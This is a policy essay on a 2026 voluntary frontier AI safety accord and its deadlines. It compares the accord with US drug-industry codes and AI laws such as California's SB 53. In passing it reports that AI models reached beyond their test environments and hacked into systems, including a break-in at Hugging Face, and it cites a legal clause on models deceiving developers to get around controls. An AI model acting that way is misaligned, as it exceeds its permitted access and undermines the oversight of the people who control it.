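The first layer includes an unusually testable promise. Companies promise to keep their models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them "in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Most earlier commitments were to follow a process, such as running tests, which a company could complete without preventing any harm. A single break-in by a model would be strong evidence that the company had failed to keep this promise, although outsiders would still have to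 find out about it.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but said they were committed to them regardless.

The accord includes no penalty, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Drug companies police each other's advertising and can take complaints to a panel, but an AI company that suspected a rival of skipping its audits would have nowhere to complain. It might not want to complain anyway, since a scandal at one AI company can bring stricter rules for all of them.

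Incidents best explain why the companies signed these particular promises. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and the clause on hacking reads like a direct response. The signers' earlier promises explain less, because none of the 2023 commitments dealt with that problem. It is harder to judge how much fear of law mattered. Trump opposed new federal rules and Congress was at an impasse, so the companies had little reason to expect a federal statute soon, but states were investigating and private lawyers had begun to sue. Zuckerberg told reporters that company leaders drafted the principles themselves. Drafting a mild commitment is a common way to head off a strict one, though nothing public shows whether that was their aim.

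The accord may also have changed less at some companies than at others. OpenAI already had a committee that reviewed each model's safety, and METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Both companies would therefore have done much of what full compliance requires even without signing. The accord could make a bigger difference at xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index that July.

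### Deadlines for December and January

The accord originally had no dates. In mid-October a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but it set up a working group on the accord, and one of its leaders began building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems to the government.

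On December 3, the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced five commitments with dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The names or duties of the team, which some companies already had |
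| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | A record of the meeting, if the company releases one |

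The first three deadlines resemble the Seoul promise to publish a framework by a set date, so outsiders should be able to count the companies that met them. The last deadline is weaker because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first met in March could say it had kept its promise because it had aimed for January.

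The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. Auditors normally compare a company's conduct with a standard, so one hired in December may have little to audit against until February. If it helped write the standards in the meantime, it would later be judging its own work. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so the board committee could hold its first review before the auditor has reported anything.

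Government pressure best explains the dates. The companies had gone nine weeks without setting any in public, then agreed to five at a meeting with the task force. All five fall before the task force's 120 days run out in mid-February, when it could recommend something stricter. The November lawsuits may have made the companies more willing to agree, since all but Nvidia were defendants in at least one. The public record doesn't show whether the companies or the officials proposed the dates. Also, a company that had already planned to hire an auditor in December gave up nothing by promising to do it.

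### Who chooses the auditor, and what it may see

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how it should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule that favored accredited firms. Her interest is a reason for caution about her proposed remedies, which include accreditation where appropriate, but anyone can check the omissions against the accord's text.

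An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid upsetting it. US law has dealt with this problem in financial auditing in several ways since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors, not the managers whose accounts are under review, has to appoint the auditor. The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a separate body inspects auditors' work. The accord has an independent committee but doesn't give it the power to appoint or dismiss the auditor, and has no equivalent of the other two protections.

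The signers also didn't specify what an auditor may see, and the scope of an audit can matter more than how carefully the auditor works. Suppose a company has a filter that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor tests the filter on 10,000 customer chats, finds that it works every time, and reports that it is effective. If the company had switched the filter off for its contractors' chats, as Anthropic did for eleven months, the report would be accurate about the customer chats but miss the failure. To find it, the auditor would need a list of every place the company runs its models and the right to check any of them.

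Anthropic and OpenAI went further that September and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Evaluators could then look for the contractor chats without waiting for the company to mention them. But the promise covers only two of the six signers, and access alone doesn't guarantee that evaluators can publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

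None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, which is useful if managers have been hiding a problem from the directors, but less so if the directors know about it and prefer to keep it quiet. Desai wants reports to describe their scope, limits and main findings clearly enough for customers and regulators to judge them. A company could do that and still withhold details that would help a hacker, much as the PMCPA publishes its rulings without naming the people who complained.

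Commentators disagree mainly about what should back up the accord. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions open.

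State consumer law could supply some of the missing enforcement. If a company announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, but the auditor was not independent or did not confirm them, a state could sue over a false statement of fact. That would be easier to prove than a claim that the company failed to take safety seriously. But the state would have very little to sue over if the company hired a weak auditor, described the audit accurately and published none of the findings.

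## How drug industry codes delayed some laws and prepared others

A voluntary code can matter even if the companies that sign it don't change their behavior, because it may persuade campaigners or legislators to stop pursuing a law. Between 2002 and 2005, the US drug industry adopted codes on payments to doctors, trial results and consumer advertising. By 2010, Congress had legislated on all three. The codes may have delayed or weakened those federal laws, and they supplied some of the wording.

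### What it takes to head off a law

Campaigning for a law costs time and money, and the campaigners may lose. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare them to a firm deciding whether to enter a market. An established company can keep a rival out by making entry unprofitable. An industry can keep campaigners out of politics by giving them part of what they want, so that the rest is no longer worth a fight. In simplified form, a code ends the campaign if:

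p × (benefit of law − benefit of code) ≤ cost of campaigning

Here p is the chance that the campaign succeeds. The benefit of the code is subtracted because the campaigners keep the code if they lose, so winning gains them only the difference.

In an invented example, a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 20 and have a 50% chance of success. A code worth 60 is just enough to stop the campaign, because the law would then add only 40, and a 50% chance of gaining 40 is worth 20, the same as the campaign's cost. If companies keep the code, the public gets 60, compared with an average of 30 from a campaign with no code in place (half of 100, minus the cost of 20).

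But if companies deliver only 40% of what they promised, the public gets 24 and would have been better off campaigning for a law. The code has to deliver at least half of its promised value to beat the campaign it replaced. Campaigners who knew the true figure would resume the campaign, since a 50% chance of gaining another 76 is worth 38, nearly twice the campaign's cost. A weak code can therefore delay a law only while outsiders overestimate it, which gives companies a reason to resist measurement.

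Under the formula, a code is unnecessary when the campaign would cost more than its expected value. If the campaign had only a 10% chance of success, it would be worth 10 and cost 20, so nobody would start it. An industry that adopted a code anyway might get credit or blame for stopping a law that would not have passed in any case.

A code can also make a law more likely. Suppose legislators see companies following the code without much trouble and become more willing to pass the law, which raises its chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The code is still worth 60, but the campaign is now worth 32 and costs 20, so it is worth running, whereas at 50% the code would have ended it.

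Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on firms' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one.

### Experiments on support for regulation

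Researchers can study whether voluntary steps reduce demand for a law more easily with surveys than with history. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that can push for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They found that fairly modest voluntary programs made all three less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

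Later experiments found much smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on participants' support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges improved Coca-Cola's reputation but didn't make the company better at persuading people to support or oppose the law.

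The second study was about insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which fewer people have fixed opinions. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about three points out of 100. Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, and this belief was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. In the formula, the first belief raises p and the second shrinks the gap between the law and the code.

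Kim and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier research, with a whole industry taking voluntary action. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than two points, and the result was marginally significant.

The effect on the general public is probably small. The drug industry's codes are harder to judge, because they covered most large companies at once and the audience that mattered was a few dozen legislators and their staff. Malhotra and colleagues tested officials and activists, but Kim and colleagues did not, and they say their results provide little evidence about whether voluntary efforts help companies that lobby regulators directly.

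### Three codes and three federal laws

| | Consumer advertising | Trial results | Payments to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry code | August 2005 | January 2005 | July 2002 |
| Federal law | September 2007 | September 2007 | March 2010 |
| Gap | Just over two years | Under three years | Nearly eight years |
| Who pressed for a law | Senators Grassley, Dodd and Kennedy | The same senators, and Representative Waxman | Senators Grassley and Kohl, and several states |
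| What the law shared with the code | Sending television ads to the FDA in advance | Much of the timetable and some exemptions | Almost nothing, though some states adopted the whole code |

Each gap is an upper limit on the delay that code could have caused, because Congress often takes years to pass a law even when no industry code delays it.

### Advertising to the public

In 1997 the FDA relaxed its rules on listing side effects, which made television commercials for prescription drugs practical. By 2005 the industry's promotional budget had risen almost fivefold, to more than $4 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Makers Set Voluntary Curbs on TV, Other Ads*. That April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd introduced a bill to make companies submit advertisements to the FDA before running them. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, asked companies to voluntarily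 wait two years before advertising a new drug to the public, so that rare side effects had time to emerge. He didn't rule out legislation.

PhRMA announced its own principles on August 2, 2005, in the hope, the Los Angeles Times reported, of avoiding tighter federal rules. Companies would:

- inform doctors about a new drug before advertising it to the public;
- give up "reminder" commercials, which name a drug without mentioning its use or risks;
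- show advertisements for drugs such as Viagra only on programs likely to draw an audience that was at least 80% adult;
- send advertisements to the FDA early enough for the agency to review them.

PhRMA set no waiting period for new drugs. In the preamble, PhRMA (2005) defended consumer advertising as a way to start informed conversations between patients and doctors. "It doesn't make sense to rely on drug companies to police themselves," Grassley said in a statement his office released the same day (Kozeny (2005), in *PhRMA announcement on direct-to-consumer advertising*).

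Some of this was already normal practice. Merck had been sending its advertisements to the FDA for some time, and Bristol-Myers Squibb had stopped advertising new drugs to consumers for their first year, as Law Journal Newsletters (2005) reported. About a week after the code came out, Pfizer announced that it would wait six months before advertising new drugs to consumers (California Healthline's *Pfizer Announces Moratorium on Direct-to-Consumer Advertisements for New Medications*). That went beyond the code, although Pfizer may have acted in response to the same pressure from Congress. The promise to submit advertisements also depended on the FDA having time to read them. Frist said the agency had received about 40,000 in 2002 and had 40 people to review them, or about 1,000 each.

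In the main study of what followed, business school professors Denis Arnold and Jim Oakley examined campaigns for Viagra, Cialis and Levitra from 2006 to 2010. In their 2013 article, they call the principles a "deceptive blocking strategy". According to *Sex, lies and television?*, an announcement from Arnold's university, UNC Charlotte, the companies had all certified that they followed the principles, but Arnold and Oakley found that the Cialis campaign consistently violated six of them, and the Viagra and Levitra campaigns five each. PhRMA neither published violations nor punished members for them.

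Arnold and Oakley counted about 500 billion viewings of these commercials, over 100 billion of them by people under 18. That share, about 20%, was roughly the most the original code allowed. But PhRMA lowered the limit to 10% in 2009, and with an average of 20% across all programs, many individual broadcasts must have been above that. In 2019, Arnold and Oakley concluded that the commercials still reached millions of children almost every day (UNC Charlotte's *Drug companies' sexually explicit ads reaching too many youngsters* (2019)).

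PhRMA responded to the 2013 article by saying that its members had gone beyond the law in submitting advertisements to the FDA, and that the study had found high compliance in describing safety information (MM+M's *Razzed for lax DTC self-policing, PhRMA accentuates the positive*). Companies could do both and still break the code's other principles, and neither point addresses the complaint that nobody enforced the code.

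### Did the code block an advertising law?

Arnold said that the industry introduced the principles at least partly to make further federal regulation unnecessary, and that they had been "largely successful". The claim about motive is well supported, but the claim of success needs evidence that Congress would have gone further without the code. The events of 2007 suggest that other obstacles to regulation mattered more.

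On April 10, 2007, Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a broad drug safety bill (NIH's *S. 1082—The Food and Drug Administration Revitalization Act*). The version that went to the full Senate would have let the government ban consumer advertising of a new drug for up to two years. Republicans had tried to remove that provision in committee and lost (Fierce Biotech's *Partisan showdown fails to stop drug advertising ban*). The industry's code had by then been in force for more than a year, yet a Senate committee still approved a stricter measure than the one Grassley and Dodd had proposed in 2005.

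The Senate dropped the ban during floor debate. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, proposed replacing it with fines of up to $150,000 for a first false or misleading advertisement and $300,000 for later ones. In his speech in the Congressional Record (2007), Roberts argued that the ban would violate the First Amendment, and he cited the American Civil Liberties Union among those who agreed. US courts have protected advertising as commercial speech since the 1970s, and *Drug Risks and Free Speech*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007, warned that they might not accept a ban meant to limit exposure to risks that nobody had yet documented.

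In *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments Of 2007*, Kennedy accepted the change as a constitutionally sound compromise. The Senate passed the bill by 93 votes to 1, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In the House, three New York Democrats helped remove a moratorium and a requirement for FDA approval before broadcast. MM+M described them as standing by the advertising industry. PR Watch's *Pill Pushers Avoid Advertising Restrictions* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that media and advertising firms, which were making a lot of money from drug commercials, had become powerful allies of the drug industry.

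The campaign had little chance of success whatever PhRMA had promised, because the courts were likely to strike down a ban and the media were lobbying against it. This resembles the case in the formula where the industry doesn't need a code. A ban may also have achieved little, since the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Effects of a Ban on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of New Prescription Drugs* later estimated that a two-year ban would probably have only small effects.

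The code could still have weakened the campaign somewhat. To restrict commercial speech, the government has to show courts that the restriction is no broader than necessary, and an industry code lets opponents argue that a milder remedy already exists. Billy Tauzin, then PhRMA's president, made a version of this argument in 2005 when he said that voluntary codes tended to work best in "a free-speech area". But Roberts and Kennedy based their objection on the Constitution, and they could have made it even if PhRMA had never written a code.

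The final law, which President George W. Bush signed on September 27, 2007, was the first to deal specifically with advertising prescription drugs to consumers, according to the FDA's *CDER 2007 Update*. It raised the maximum fines to $250,000 and $500,000, which had no equivalent in the industry's code, and it allowed the agency to require companies to submit television advertisements before broadcast (FDA's *Regulatory Information about Biologics Advertising & Promotional Labeling*). The submission requirement closely matches what companies had promised in 2005. Roberts told the Senate that many of them were already submitting advertisements in advance, which made the requirement easy to put into law.

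Anything stronger still needed new legislation. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* listed the powers the FDA would need from Congress, including the power to approve advertisements before release and to prohibit them when a drug was new. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that the FDA would instead rewrite its own rules to close what HHS, the US health department, called a loophole dating from 1997. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the rule to take a year or more and to face a free-speech challenge (*FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*). The free-speech obstacle of 2007 therefore remained 18 years later, which is another reason to doubt that the industry's code was the main obstacle.

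### Trial results in the same law

The 2007 law also made companies register more trials and report their results. Fernández-González found the first proposal for a registry covering all of medicine in a letter that the researcher Thomas Chalmers published 30 years earlier, in 1977. In 1986 John Simes compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with registered ones, found that they gave different answers about the treatment, and called for an international registry. Experts at a workshop in Brussels in 1991 agreed that all trials should be in one. PhRMA made its first promise about results in 2002, so industry codes can't explain the first 25 years of delay.

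Once companies began posting results, researchers used them. McGauran and colleagues describe a study of antidepressants for which the FDA withheld relevant data from nine of 47 trials. None of the nine had shown a significant advantage over placebo. Data from four of them were on GlaxoSmithKline's website. Another team used the site to find unsuccessful trials of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, that the company had never published in detail. These examples show that disclosure can help researchers find missing trial data, but they are poor evidence for voluntary action because GlaxoSmithKline agreed to the site to settle the Paxil suit.

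The registries also helped supporters of a law answer the claim that publishing results was impractical, and they gave legislators a model to copy. In 2005 Maine passed a law requiring companies to disclose trials of the drugs they sold there, going back to October 2002, the same starting month PhRMA had chosen for its own database.

State laws made a single federal rule less of a threat to the industry, because a company that ran trials for a national market could soon have faced a different disclosure rule in each state. The 2007 law protected companies from this through federal preemption, which barred states from imposing their own requirements for registering trials or reporting results once the expanded federal registry was in place.

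Kennedy told the Senate that disclosure should be compulsory because of poor compliance with the 1997 registration law and the hidden Paxil trials. He did not treat the industry's promises as a reason to wait, apparently because of the companies' record under the old law.

The congressional calendar influenced the date of the law more than any code did. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Without a new law by the end of September 2007, the FDA would have lost nearly $400 million a year. MM+M noted that the bill was expected to pass for this reason. Legislators could attach trial reporting to a bill that both parties needed to pass, and neither the industry, which wanted quick reviews, nor its critics had much reason to let it fail. The previous renewal was in 2002, two years before the Paxil suit made hidden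 trials a national issue, so 2007 was the first chance to do this after the scandal.

A separate bill might have passed sooner. Grassley and Dodd had proposed a compulsory registry by 2005, and the industry's joint position that January may have made it seem less urgent. If so, the code delayed the law by at most 32 months. However, Kennedy described the 2007 bill as the product of two and a half years of hearings, which would account for most of that time.

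### What the trial law copied, and what it did not

The 2007 law gave companies 21 days to register a trial. The industry's joint position had set the same limit, but so had the 1997 law, so the limit can't be credited to the industry. The 2007 law's one-year period for posting results also resembles the joint position's, although the two often counted the year from different dates.

Congress also kept some of the industry's exceptions. The law left out phase I trials, much as companies had left out exploratory ones. Like the joint position, it at first required results only for approved products, so a company could still withhold the results for a drug that failed in development. Federal rules did not extend the requirement to unapproved products until 2017.

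On the most disputed point, though, Congress sided with the journal editors and the World Health Organization. The law made companies disclose, at registration, four of the five items that the industry had wanted the option to keep secret, including the primary outcome. By 2007 most companies were already entering this information to publish in the leading journals, so the law required little new of them.

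Congress considered compulsory trial reporting and the advertising ban in the same months for the 2007 law, and the industry had adopted a code on each subject in 2005. The final law kept trial reporting but dropped the ban. If the codes had decided the outcome, both proposals should have fared alike. The most obvious differences are that the ban faced a constitutional objection and opposition from the media, while a scandal and the failure of an earlier law supported the case for trial reporting.

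The comparison is limited because a ban was more drastic than anything in the trial provisions. Milder advertising rules did pass, which fits the theory quite well. When a code already covers most of what a mild law would require, companies lose little by accepting the law, so the code does little to prevent it.

### Gifts and payments to doctors

PhRMA's code on dealing with doctors took effect in July 2002. It barred sales representatives from offering entertainment such as golf or theater tickets, but they could still bring modest meals to a presentation, give items worth up to $100 that benefited patients, and hand out pens and notepads. Companies could also keep paying doctors reasonable fees to speak and consult. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA lawyer who represented drug companies, told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that such voluntary efforts had curbed improper payments.

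The code had more legal force than PhRMA's other promises. Federal law made it a crime to pay doctors for prescribing drugs under government health programs, and in 2003 the health department's inspector general advised companies that following the code would reduce their risk of breaking that law. A company that ignored the code lost a useful defense, though it wasn't automatically guilty of a crime.

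California went further with a 2004 law that requires drug companies to adopt a compliance program that includes the PhRMA code, set an annual limit on what they spend on gifts and other promotional items for each doctor, and publish a yearly declaration that they are following the program. The voluntary code became part of a binding law almost unchanged, within about two years.

Copying the code saved California's legislators the work of deciding which meals and gifts were acceptable, but they also adopted its gaps. Each company sets its own spending limit, so one with a limit of $3,000 per doctor could spend $2,900 and truthfully declare that it had complied. The statute includes no specific penalty. And because companies must update their programs when PhRMA revises the code, a trade group can change what a state law requires. PhRMA tightened the rules this way in 2009, when it banned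 branded pens and mugs, but it could in principle also loosen them.

Massachusetts used PhRMA's code as a starting point for regulation. In 2008 it ordered its health department to write rules at least as strict as the code. It went further by requiring public disclosure of payments and setting fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

### The Sunshine Act

The federal law on payments differed from the code by requiring public disclosure. Grassley and Senator Herb Kohl introduced the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in September 2007, and Congress passed a version of it in March 2010 as part of President Barack Obama's health reform. Makers of drugs and medical devices have to report almost every payment or gift to a doctor worth $10 or more, and the government publishes the reports with the doctors' names. A company that fails to report a payment can be fined up to $10,000, or up to $100,000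 if it did so knowingly.

The 2002 code restricted certain gifts but did not require companies to disclose payments, so state laws were better models for disclosure legislation. Minnesota had required companies to report payments since the 1990s, and Vermont passed a disclosure law in 2002. Those laws also showed legislators what could go wrong. In Vermont, for example, companies could keep payments from the public by labeling them trade secrets.

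The nearly eight years between the code and the federal law are the longest interval of the three, and at first sight the best evidence of delay. The code may well have made gifts seem like a problem that companies were dealing with, but it did nothing for anyone who wanted to know what a particular doctor had received. On that question, the formula's gap between the law and the code was as wide as it had been before 2002.

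The bill took two and a half years to pass, about as long as the trial provisions. PhRMA came out in support of a revised version in 2008. By then several states had disclosure laws or were considering them, and the federal act would stop states from requiring the same information separately. As with trial results, the industry's resistance weakened when the alternative to a federal law was a collection of state laws. Passage again depended on a larger bill that would pass or fail for other reasons.

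The act made payments public but did not end them. Zarei, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, report that US doctors and teaching hospitals received $3.6 billion from industry in 2019, not counting research funding, and that almost half of doctors receive something each year. They also cite a US study in which a 10% increase in payments was associated with a 1.8% increase in drug costs. This correlation does not show that payments raise costs, because companies may pay more to doctors who already prescribe a lot. Researchers could hardly have looked for this correlation without a public record of who received what.

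### Voluntary disclosure in Britain

British drug companies publish their payments under an industry code. In 2016, the ABPI opened a public database, Disclosure UK, covering payments made in 2015. It shows which companies paid which doctors and how much, so it resembles the American database in form.

The main difference is that doctors could refuse to be named under the industry code but cannot under the American law. When a doctor refused, the company added the payment to an anonymous total. Suppose a company pays ten doctors £1,000 each and another doctor £40,000, and only the last one refuses. More than 90% of the doctors are named, but they received only 20% of the money. Because the doctors who are paid the most have the strongest reason to refuse, a high consent rate is weak evidence of openness.

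The theory that voluntary codes head off laws fits Britain's system better than it fits PhRMA's 2002 code. The British system covers what a disclosure law would, so anyone who proposes such a law has to explain why the existing database is not good enough. In 2022, six years after the database opened and 12 years after the Sunshine Act, Parliament let ministers require companies to disclose payments, but companies had no duty to do so until ministers used that power.

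Even so, nobody can show that Britain would have acted sooner without the database. Unlike the United States, Britain had no conflicting local laws to push companies toward a national rule, and ministers had shown little sign of planning a statute before 2016. The database may also have strengthened the case for a statute, because its anonymous totals showed how much it left out.

Zarei and colleagues, writing for policymakers in Iran, recommend starting with self-regulation to make openness normal, then requiring companies to disclose. They based this on a review of 44 articles and the views of seven experts, two of whom represented the industry. The American record partly supports their advice, because companies found the trial law easier to accept once journals had made them register their trials. But the advice works only if someone sets a date for the second step, and none of PhRMA's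 codes included one.

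## Whether AI commitments are leading to law or standing in for it

Some of the AI industry's promises became law quickly. In May 2024 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and by January 2026 a California law required the largest of them to publish and follow one. New York and the European Union have adopted related rules. Congress has passed no comparable law. Federal officials have relied on agreements with the companies and, in June 2026, on powers meant for controlling exports.

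### How a promise became a duty in California

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

California legislators explicitly linked *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) to voluntary commitments. They wrote in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. The voluntary frameworks showed that such a duty was practical, and the gaps in them were the argument for making it compulsory.

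The law covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. Several resemble earlier promises, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. The law also covers the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe while the company is using it internally, a risk the earlier texts barely addressed.

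Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model. The White House commitments of 2023 called for similar reports but set no deadline, so Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its report. A company that did the same today would probably break the law, unless it could show that the release was mainly for evaluating the model.

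A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so a watchdog group that spots a breach can't go to court under this law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

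Each company still decides most of what its framework promises. If a company writes that it "will consider" outside testing, it can comply by considering it and then deciding against it. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law did not require it to keep. California's 2004 law on drug marketing has a similar weakness, since it requires companies to follow a code that their own trade group can rewrite.

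The law's incident-reporting rules are narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under a clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

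Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, companies also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Instead, they send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential.

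### New York and Europe

New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when California enacted its law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law more closely. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

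The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can do this. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and others, and its safety chapter calls for a framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul.

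| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to manage risk |
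| What they must report to officials | Critical incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Can a company be punished for breaking its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Not for that alone, but the breach can help show that it broke the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
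| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The maximum penalty for a large company is much higher in Europe than in California. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that amount.

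### Why the EU code is more than a promise

Signing the EU code is voluntary and gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still follow the act, and has to convince the Commission that some other method of showing compliance is adequate.

Suppose the Commission asks two companies how they assess whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Company A has signed the code, so it can send the framework and model report the code calls for, and officials will mainly check whether it followed the code's steps. Company B hasn't signed, so it must explain why its method satisfies the act and should expect more questions, even if the method is equally good. The Commission can't fine Company B merely for refusing to sign. It can still penalize Company A for skipping the tests, despite the signature.

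Signing the code can therefore spare a company work and legal uncertainty. The White House and Seoul commitments offered no similar benefit, because there was no statute that signing could help a company comply with. Companies can also decline all or part of the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

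SB 53 has a smaller provision of this kind. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but if it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable under state law.

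### The argument over SB 1047

People who argue that promises stand in for law often start with the defeat of SB 1047, a more ambitious predecessor to SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

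The best-known arguments against the bill didn't depend on the companies' promises. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks because differing state laws could slow innovation. Other opponents worried that developers who share their models openly would become liable for how other people used them. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

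Supporters of the bill made more use of the promises. Wiener argued that the bill only required the largest developers to test their most powerful models for safety, which they had already committed to do. After the veto, he said that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. The promises had made a law seem more reasonable, the opposite of what an industry would want from a code meant to prevent one.

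SB 1047 would have gone well beyond the companies' voluntary commitments, which did not include annual outside audits or letting a state decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. SB 53 dropped those requirements and kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without a legal requirement, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Such a law also benefits companies that already publish a framework, because it makes their rivals publish one too.

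In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is clearer evidence of substitution than anything in the SB 1047 debate, because OpenAI was proposing that a voluntary agreement should satisfy a state law. Legislators accepted the idea only for incident reporting, and only for federal standards at least as strict as their own.

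### Preemption with and without a federal rule

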